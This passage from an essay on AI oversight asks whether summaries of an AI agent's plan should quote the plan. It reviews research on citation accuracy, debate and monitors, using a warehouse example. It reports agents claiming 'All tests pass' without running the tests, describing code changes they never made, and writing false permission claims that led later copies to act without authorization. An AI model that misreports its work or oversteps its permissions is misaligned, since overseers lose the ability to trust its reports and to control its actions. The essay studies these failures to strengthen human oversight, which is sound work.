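| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 do equally well on the exact-match check, but the share of claims a reader could confirm from the quotations alone was twice as large for GPT-5.4 as for Opus 5. Nearly all of Opus 5's quotations supported at least part of the claim. The search for better quotations showed that the guidelines supported most of the remaining claims too, so the usual problem was quoting too little. Longer claims need more support, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that length did not fully explain the gap between the models.

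Even a well-chosen quotation is only as reliable as its source. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. A source's unreliability matters less for a summary, which only has to be faithful to that source.

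Some true claims have no short quotation to support them. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher"; supporting it would require a list of every president's occupations. The same problem affects claims about proportions and claims that something is absent from a document. A summary limited to quotations can include such claims only if the source states them.

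### Usefulness and checking time

If exact quotations save readers time, the extra space may be worthwhile. Worledge and colleagues tested this with five kinds of answer, from pure extract to free text:

- An extract is a list of passages from the sources, each about 1,000 characters long.
- A quoted answer joins word-for-word quotations with a few other words.
- A paraphrased answer rewords the quotations but keeps all their information.
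- An entailed answer may also drop details and draw conclusions, but adds nothing that the quotations do not imply.
- An abstractive answer may add claims of its own.

GPT-4 wrote the quoted answers, then rewrote each one to produce the paraphrased, entailed and abstractive versions. Because all four kinds of answer start from the same quotations, the comparison between them is fairly well controlled. Worledge and colleagues also compared two other systems. In one, GPT-4 answered without any sources and Google's Vertex software looked for supporting passages afterwards. The other was Google's Gemini assistant, as it was in August and September 2024.

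The 480 questions came from four sets: ordinary web searches, the same kind of search with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that require combining several facts, and requests for medical advice. Thirty-one crowd workers rated the answers for fluency and usefulness. They also judged whether the cited sources supported everything in each sentence, while the researchers timed them.

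As systems became more abstractive, perceived usefulness rose by as much as 200%, the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50%, and checking a sentence took up to three times as long. These are differences between systems at the two extremes. The 200% figure is hard to interpret because workers rated usefulness from 1 to 3, so the average could rise that much only if every extract got a 1 and every abstractive answer a 3. The researchers may have compared something else, such as the share of answers with the top rating.

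The third column of their error counts shows how often a sentence cited a source that did not fully support it. Such a sentence is more worrying than one with no citation, because the reader has to check the source to discover the problem.

| Kind of answer | Fully supported sentences | Cited but not fully supported | Average words | Citations per cited sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 90% | 3% | 57 | 1.19 |
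| Paraphrased | 89% | 8% | 60 | 1.33 |
| Entailed | 85% | 12% | 33 | 1.90 |
| Abstractive | 76% | 14% | 38 | 1.75 |
| GPT-4, citations added afterwards | 43% | 18% | 34 | 3.14 |
| Gemini | 17% | 13% | 48 | 1.00 |

Rewording the quotations lowered the share of fully supported sentences by less than 2 points, and condensing them lowered it by about 4 more. The largest drop came from writing the answer first and looking for sources later. The headline fall of 50% therefore comes mostly from how the systems found their citations, and only a small part comes from paraphrase.

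Quotation has a clearer advantage in the third column, where about 3% of sentences in quoted answers had a citation that did not fully support them, compared with 8% in paraphrased answers and 12% in entailed ones. Most of the unsupported sentences in quoted answers had no citation, which a reader can see at once.

Quotation also made checking faster. Workers took over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one, although both kinds of answer contained the same information. Some of the slower checking further along the range is due to more sources per sentence, but Gemini's sentences cited only one source each and still took longer to check than those in the first four rows. The difference remained when the researchers looked only at fully supported sentences, so it was not due to errors either.

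The workers were instructed to trust that every quotation was word for word, so they only had to consider whether the context changed its meaning. If a system had no exact-match check, readers would have to check the wording themselves and would lose some of the time saved.

Measuring checking time per sentence also favors quoted answers, because they contain more sentences. Entailed answers were 42% shorter on average, which saved reading time. But when every sentence had a citation, checking a whole entailed answer took about as long as checking a whole quoted one, or longer.

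Among 1,383 citations in quoted answers in this study, the researchers confirmed only three in which the source did not support the text, all of them quotations taken out of context. In one, the system answered a question about property rights in India by quoting a statement from a multiple-choice question on a web page. The rate is so low partly because a citation counted as correct if its source supported any part of the sentence. Workers also saw only a short passage of the source, so they would have missed a correction outside that passage.

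### Which questions suit quotation

Quoted answers received the top rating for usefulness in about 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of question. Worledge and colleagues examined the rest for faults, and an answer could have more than one.

| Questions | Quoted answers below the top rating | Main faults among those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Web searches | 31% | Too long (38%), no relevant source found (28%), answer in the source but not quoted (25%) |
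| Explanations for a third-grader | 28% | Unsuitable style (72%), too long (44%) |
| Combining several facts | 26% | Too long (63%), no conclusion (53%) |
| Medical advice | 19% | Too long (80%) |

One question that required combining facts was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer gave four accurate quotations from which a reader could work out that one director was Argentine and the other British, without stating the answer, whereas the entailed answer began with "No". For such questions, and for medical advice, condensing and drawing conclusions made the answers more useful, but paraphrasing did not. Explanations for a third-grader improved at each step away from quotation, because even a paraphrase could replace "bicameral" and "synodical" with simpler words.

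Quoted answers did best on medical advice, where mistakes can be most harmful. But the sources were articles from WebMD, a health website for the general public, so their wording already suited the readers. Even so, one answer about how often to test blood sugar used nine quotations, several of them about how to use the testing device.

Worledge and colleagues recommend extracts or quoted answers when mistakes could have serious consequences and the source is already in a suitable form, as when lawyers search case documents. When mistakes could have serious consequences but the material needs rewording or reasoning, they recommend paraphrased or entailed answers and say experts still have to check them.

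The study's models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably write better answers of every kind and cite them more accurately. They would be less likely to remove the difference in checking time, since a reader still has to compare a paraphrase with its source. The study measured how long workers took to check citations when told to, but not whether ordinary readers would check them or make better decisions as a result, and using newer models would not change that.

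### Deciding from checked quotations alone

Several experiments have tested decisions directly by having a judge answer a multiple-choice question about a long text. The judge can't read the text properly and relies on arguments from advocates who have read it. Most of the experiments were designed to study debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

In the earliest study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave human judges an argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer, each with snippets from the text. One question asked what showed that a space pilot named Si was humble. The correct answer was that he did not realize people at a bar would consider him a celebrity, and the wrong one was his behavior at a banquet where he received a gold watch. Judges could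 also look at the text for 90 seconds. The arguments did not make judges more accurate, but snippets alone did, so the quoted text was more useful than the explanations of it.

Later experiments let the advocates respond to each other. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used questions about stories that were meant to be hard to answer from one short quotation but easy for anyone who understood the whole story. Advocates could show the judge word-for-word passages from the story. In the debates, two advocates defended opposing answers. In a second setup, called consultancy, a single advocate defended one answer, which was wrong half the time. The judge could question the advocates before deciding.

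Human judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In consultancies, a judge who always believed the single advocate would have been right 50% of the time, so judges could often tell when the advocate was arguing for the wrong answer. They were still wrong in about a quarter of consultancies, even though the quotations were genuine. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of the errors in consultancies between people to advocates who obscured the relevant evidence. An exact-match check cannot prevent this because it examines only the passages an advocate chose to show. In debates, 46% of the errors came from mistakes by the honest advocate, such as not presenting the evidence that would have settled the question.

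Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human advocates with language models and automated the check. After the advocates had finished, a program compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified or unverified. The researchers told the judges not to trust unverified quotations, and to treat words in ordinary quotation marks as unverified too. With two advocates, weaker language models acting as judges answered 76% of questions correctly, up from 48% without any help, and human judges answered 88% correctly, up from 60%. Training or selecting the advocates to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which suggests that persuasion did not mainly help the side with the wrong answer.

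*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used the same system of verified quotations with language models as judges. On questions about texts they could not read, the judges were more accurate with debate than with a single advocate or no advocate. On tasks where the judge had all the information from the start, debate improved less consistently on the judge answering alone.

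These comparisons show that a single advocate with genuine quotations can mislead a judge, and that a second advocate with access to the same text reduces such errors. They do not show how much of the judges' accuracy came from the exact-match check, because they vary the number of advocates but keep the quotations. A summary usually has only one author, and its readers have a harder task than these judges, who knew which question mattered and which answers were possible, and so could ask for the evidence they needed.

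## Should a summary of an AI system's plan have to quote the plan?

Some AI systems, called agents, carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's database. An agent may first propose a plan and wait for a person to approve it. If the plan is too long or too technical for that person, they have to rely on a summary, which the agent may well have written itself.

As agents take on longer tasks, each approval will probably cover more steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action these agents take, and recommends that people make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible the actions are. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong input to a single command.

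Showing people more of the plan helps only up to a point. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a user study of AI assistants that plan before they act, describes a trade-off in which details help users find flaws but require more mental effort. In the three user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they read long lists of an agent's actions. Summarizing groups of steps shortened the lists but could hide errors.

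### What researchers have proposed and tested

Nobody appears to have proposed requiring plan summaries to quote the plan, or tested whether this would help. The argument therefore rests mainly on the studies of news, how-to texts and question answering, with some support from research on how agents describe their own work.

A few proposals come close to requiring quotation. In *Human in the loop*, a set of interface rules for agents, limecloud says that a request for approval should include a short explanation, the level of risk and, when relevant, a reference to evidence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, suggest linking the claims in an agent's final report to the log of its actions. A claim that the agent did something would link to that action, and a claim about a result, such as "the bug is fixed", would link to the action that verified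 it. Under both proposals, the summary would point to evidence but could be worded freely.

Two experiments have also studied how people judge plans, though neither compared quotations with free text. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), participants rated their trust in plans and accepted or rejected some of them, and one group received an explanation of the plan. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions about an AI plan make people less likely to accept bad work.

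The closest thing to a plan summary that researchers have studied on a large scale is the description an agent attaches to a proposed code change, which a developer then accepts or rejects. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) used a program to compare 23,247 such descriptions with the code and flagged 1.7% as clearly inconsistent. That figure is rough because, in a sample labeled by people, the program found only 55% of the clearly inconsistent descriptions, and 26% of the descriptions it flagged were false alarms. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) used different measures and also found that agents' descriptions generally match their changes.

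The types of error matter more here than the rate. Gong and colleagues classified 432 descriptions that were partly or fully inconsistent with the code. In 45.4% of them, the main problem was a claimed change that the agent had not made, and in 22.0% the description understated how much had changed. If plan summaries go wrong in similar ways, requiring quotations would help with invented changes, because the plan would contain nothing to quote, but it would not help with understatements.

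### An example

Suppose that a company supplies medicines to hospitals and asks an AI system to plan its move to a new warehouse. A real plan might run to hundreds of pages. This one has eight steps:

1. List all stock at the old warehouse by item and expiry date.
2. Mark as surplus any item that no hospital has ordered in the past 90 days.
3. Book six refrigerated trucks for Saturday.
4. Stop taking hospital orders at 6 p.m. on Friday.
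5. Move all stock that is not surplus to the new warehouse on Saturday.
6. Check the delivered items against the list from step 1.
7. Destroy all surplus stock on Sunday.
8. Resume hospital orders from the new warehouse at 6 a.m. on Monday.

The plan has two serious flaws. Hospitals may go months without ordering the antidote to a rare poison, so step 2 would mark it as surplus and step 7 would destroy it. The plan also has no backup supply for a hospital that runs out of something over the weekend.

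A free paraphrase could hide both flaws:

> The company will move its stock to the new warehouse over the weekend and destroy any surplus, while a backup supplier covers urgent orders.

The system invented the backup supplier, perhaps because plans of this kind usually have one. The sentence is fluent and reassuring, and a manager who reads only the summary has no reason to doubt it.

A summary made of exact quotations removes the invention but still hides what step 7 means:

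> "Move all stock that is not surplus to the new warehouse on Saturday." "Destroy all surplus stock on Sunday."

Both quotations pass an exact-match check. But "surplus" usually means more than anyone needs, and a reader who has not seen the definition in step 2 will understand it that way. ExtEval, the metric by Zhang, Wan and Bansal, does not check whether a summary uses a defined term without its definition.

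A linked summary can combine the two steps in new words:

> On Sunday, the company will destroy every item that no hospital has ordered in the past 90 days. [Steps 2 and 7]

The reader can now see the danger without knowing how the plan uses "surplus", and can open the two steps to check the sentence. But a system could write a worse sentence that is just as well supported, such as "The company will destroy surplus stock on Sunday", linked only to step 7.

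### Four designs

A company that wants plan summaries to rest on the plan's own words could choose among four designs:

- Extracts only: the summary consists of sentences copied from the plan.
- Quoted summary: a few other words join marked, word-for-word quotations.
- Linked summary: the text is free, but every sentence links to a quotation that supports it.
- Free summary with a separate extract: the agent summarizes its plan freely, and a different system chooses passages to show beside it.

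The table applies them to the warehouse plan. The last column counts the words needed to state step 7 and the definition it depends on.

| Design | Can it include the invented supplier? | Can it hide what "surplus" means? | Can it say there is no backup? | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts only | No | Yes | No | 21 |
| Quoted summary | Only outside the quotation marks | Yes | Only outside the quotation marks | 22 |
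| Linked summary | Yes, if nobody catches the false link | Yes | Yes, but no quotation can support it | 18, plus 21 if the reader opens the links |
| Free summary with a separate extract | Yes, but nothing in the extract will match it | Yes, if the extract leaves out step 2 | Yes | 18 + 21 |

Extracts give the firmest guarantee against invented steps and altered numbers, because a program can confirm that every sentence comes from the plan. They can still suffer from bad selection and lost context, as in the news extracts that Zhang, Wan and Bansal checked, and they take up the most space when the plan is long.

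A quoted summary reads better, but the exact-match check does not cover the joining words. For example, "The company will safely 'Destroy all surplus stock on Sunday'" quotes the plan exactly but adds "safely", which the plan does not support. One solution is to allow only joining words from a fixed list, such as "then", "if" and "the plan states", though this would make some summaries clumsy. Even accurate quotation makes a text less useful to readers. Worledge and colleagues looked at quoted answers that readers had rated below the top score for usefulness. A paraphrase of the same quotations got the top score in 65% of cases, and a version that could also condense them and draw conclusions got it in 90%.

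A linked summary keeps those advantages, but its safety depends on the links being correct, which only a person or another model can judge. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that makes such links for work an agent has already done. The system records the agent's messages, actions and files, and a language model then connects each conclusion to the actions and checks behind it. Kim and colleagues warn that only the records can be relied on by themselves, because the links are the model's interpretation.

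Models can accept far too many such links. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model check 99 claims from agents' reports against the agents' logs. The model accepted 67% of the claims as supported, but a person who read the same logs accepted only 36%. One agent had reported "All tests pass", although it had only searched the test files and never run them. The sample was not random, so neither figure can be used to estimate how often agents' claims are false, but a check this lenient would let many false links through.

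False links are hardest to notice when the quotation is on the right subject but supports only part of the summary's claim. Worledge and colleagues found 23 wrong citations among the 998 they examined in condensed answers, and 61% of the 23 were of this kind. In the warehouse example, a summary might link to step 6 to support the claim that staff will check the temperature of every medicine on arrival. Step 6 does describe a check on arrival, but only against a list.

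Showing a free summary beside a separately chosen extract requires two systems and about twice the reading. Its advantage over the other designs is that the summarizer doesn't control what the reader sees of the plan. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) provides some evidence on how this works in practice. It describes a system that picks out the web pages an agent relied on for its answer and highlights the relevant parts. Over 96 tasks, the system found 86% of the pages that people had marked as evidence, and 80% of the pages it picked had been marked.

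Fourteen people then checked eight answers each, half with *HANSEL* and half with ordinary links to the pages. When they got the answer right, they took an average of 130 seconds with *HANSEL* and 168 without. They were right in 82% of cases with it and 75% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the agent's answer was wrong, they failed to correct it about a third of the time even with *HANSEL*. The highlighted evidence saved time, but it is unclear whether it helped people catch more errors. Checking one answer after the agent has finished is also simpler than looking for an unknown flaw in a plan.

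The four designs would be fairly easy to compare directly. Researchers could plant known flaws in some plans, such as a hidden definition or a missing backup, give approvers the same amount of time with each kind of summary, and count how many flaws they caught and how many sound plans they wrongly rejected. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues for testing oversight by what people detect, instead of treating an approval button as enough.

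### The case for a rule

The best argument for requiring quotation is that a program can then find invented content with very little computation. If every safeguard in a summary has to be an exact quotation, the system can't mention a backup supplier unless the plan does. The program can block approval until the system corrects any violation, and it avoids the leniency of the model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested.

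Even rare false statements in a summary can do harm. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied the summaries that agents write for themselves when a task grows too long for the model to take in at once. A new copy of the model reads the summary and continues the work. Chu gave two small models tasks with a fixed record of what they were allowed to do, and found at least one false statement of permission in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's. When Chu replaced these statements with neutral filler, the next copy did something unauthorized in 7 of 120 runs, down from 24. In a later set of 48 runs, the number fell only from 17 to 11. A person might be more suspicious of a summary than these models were, but a person who can't follow the full plan would have little basis for doubting it.

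Quotation also makes disputes easier to settle. Suppose the company destroys the antidote and the manager says that nobody mentioned it. If the summary quoted steps 2 and 7, anyone can look up what the manager approved, whereas the two sides could argue about what a paraphrase implied. Quoting also helps before approval, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to a coding agent, advises users who object to part of a plan to quote the step. Quoting works only if the plan stays fixed. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of agents, would number the versions of each plan, and changes made after approval could trigger a new review.

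A weaker argument for quotations is that they let the approver see parts of the plan without relying on the system's retelling. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human oversight means little unless people can see for themselves what an agent is doing, and that current agents decide how to present their work. Quotations help only slightly with this if the agent chooses them.

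### The case against

The most obvious weakness of a quotation rule is that the summarizer can choose which passages to quote. Of the 42 false permissions in Chu's study, 18 followed an approval that someone had later withdrawn, and 21 followed a comment by someone who had no authority to approve anything, such as "cron tweaks don't need approval" (cron is a program that runs tasks on a schedule). In those 39 cases, the agent could probably have supported its mistake with an exact quotation. The quotation would have passed an exact-match check and made the mistaken claim look more reliable.

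The fact an approver most needs may also not appear in any sentence of the plan. The warehouse plan lists when orders stop and resume, but doesn't mention that hospitals will be unable to order for 60 hours. An extract can include both times and let the reader calculate the gap, but it can't show that a backup is missing, because there is no text to copy. A strict quotation rule would forbid the sentence "Hospitals cannot order for 60 hours, and the plan has no backup supply," which is probably the most useful one anyone could write about this plan.

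The plan's wording may also be useless to the reader. Step 2 could have read "Set status = S for all SKUs with zero 90-day velocity", which a warehouse specialist would understand to mean the same thing as the current wording. Quoting it would satisfy the rule, but the manager wouldn't understand it. People ask for summaries of technical plans largely because they can't read the originals, so a rule that preserves the original wording may defeat the purpose. Worledge and colleagues prefer rewording to quotation for a similar task, explaining legal documents to people without legal training.

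Finally, the same system usually writes both the plan and the summary. It can therefore word the plan so that quotations from it sound reassuring, by calling the items "surplus" and defining the term in a different step. This could happen without any intent to deceive. If a developer trained the system on whether people approved its plans, training would favor wording that got approved, which might well include reassuring labels. This is speculation, since nobody has tested it. A system that carries out its own plan would also have more freedom to word it this way, because it can get by with vaguer instructions than truck drivers and warehouse staff need.

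A news article or an automatically recorded log of an agent's actions exists before anyone summarizes it, but a plan is only the system's account of what it will do. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, agents on average never carried out about 28% of the steps they had planned. When their work departed from the plan, their final reports tended to resemble the plan more than the work. A perfectly faithful summary of a plan can therefore be a poor guide to what the system will do, even if it quotes the plan.

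### Narrower rules

Each of these objections has a partial answer, and none of the answers requires the whole summary to consist of quotations.

Because an agent that summarizes its own plan can choose which parts to quote, a separate monitor should make the selection. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested how well current models can do this for coding agents. They collected 100 real sessions, including many in which a user later objected to one of the agent's decisions. Eight models, acting as monitors, saw only what came before the objection and had to identify the decision that the user should have checked and point to the evidence for it. On three measures that run from 0 to 1, no model scored above 0.61, even when a program had first organized the record for it. Such a monitor would miss many important decisions, but it would still add a check that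 the agent's own summary lacks. The monitor should preferably be a different model from the agent, since a copy may overlook the same things.

Sun and colleagues also tested something close to the missing backup. They deleted conditions from a document describing a program, then asked monitors to find the behavior in the code that the document no longer mentioned. The code still contained that behavior, whereas a backup that nobody planned appears in neither the plan nor the summary. A monitor can detect that it is missing only from prior knowledge of what such plans should contain.

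Mandatory topics supply that knowledge in advance. The company could require every plan summary to say which steps nobody can undo, who will be affected, what happens if a step fails and what the backup is. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* goes further by requiring the plan itself to list each step's inputs, outputs and expected side effects, and to include rules for recovering from failure and for calling in a person. In the warehouse plan, the recovery field would be empty, and a program could flag that without understanding medicines. But a system could fill the field with "standard procedures apply", so someone still has to read the answers.

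The experiment by Ghosh and colleagues gives this idea some support. They had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some answered questions about what the plan assumed, some about what would happen if a step changed, some both, and some neither. The questions about assumptions did the most to stop people from accepting poor work, and did not add to their mental effort. Participants nevertheless thought the what-if questions were more helpful, which is a reason not to choose a design based on users' preferences. Writing tasks are much less risky than moving medicines, but a question such as "What does this plan assume about items that nobody has ordered lately?" would lead a manager straight to the antidote.

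The third reply is to require quotation only where exact wording matters most, which is for commitments, quantities and conditions. The system could explain everything else in its own words. For the warehouse plan, the result might be:

> The company will move its hospital supplies to a new warehouse over a weekend. On Sunday it will "Destroy all surplus stock", where surplus means "any item that no hospital has ordered in the past 90 days". Hospitals cannot place orders for 60 hours, from "6 p.m. on Friday" until "6 a.m. on Monday". The plan mentions no backup supply for that time.

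Only 24 of the summary's 63 words are quoted, but they include the action that nobody can undo, the definition that makes it dangerous and the two times. A program can check all of these against the plan. It could also flag any number outside quotation marks, such as the 60 hours, for someone to verify. Checking the summary's last sentence means searching the whole plan, though a single mention of a backup would disprove it.

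The narrower rule has a loophole, because someone has to decide which statements count as commitments or conditions. If the agent decides, it can treat the destruction of the stock as a background detail and leave it out. The rule would work better if the plan marked these items. Contracts often capitalize the terms they define, and a plan could do the same. A program could then reject any summary that quoted "Surplus" without its definition. This check would have caught the misleading quotation of step 7, but it would not help if the plan never defined the term or if the definition was too technical for the manager to understand.
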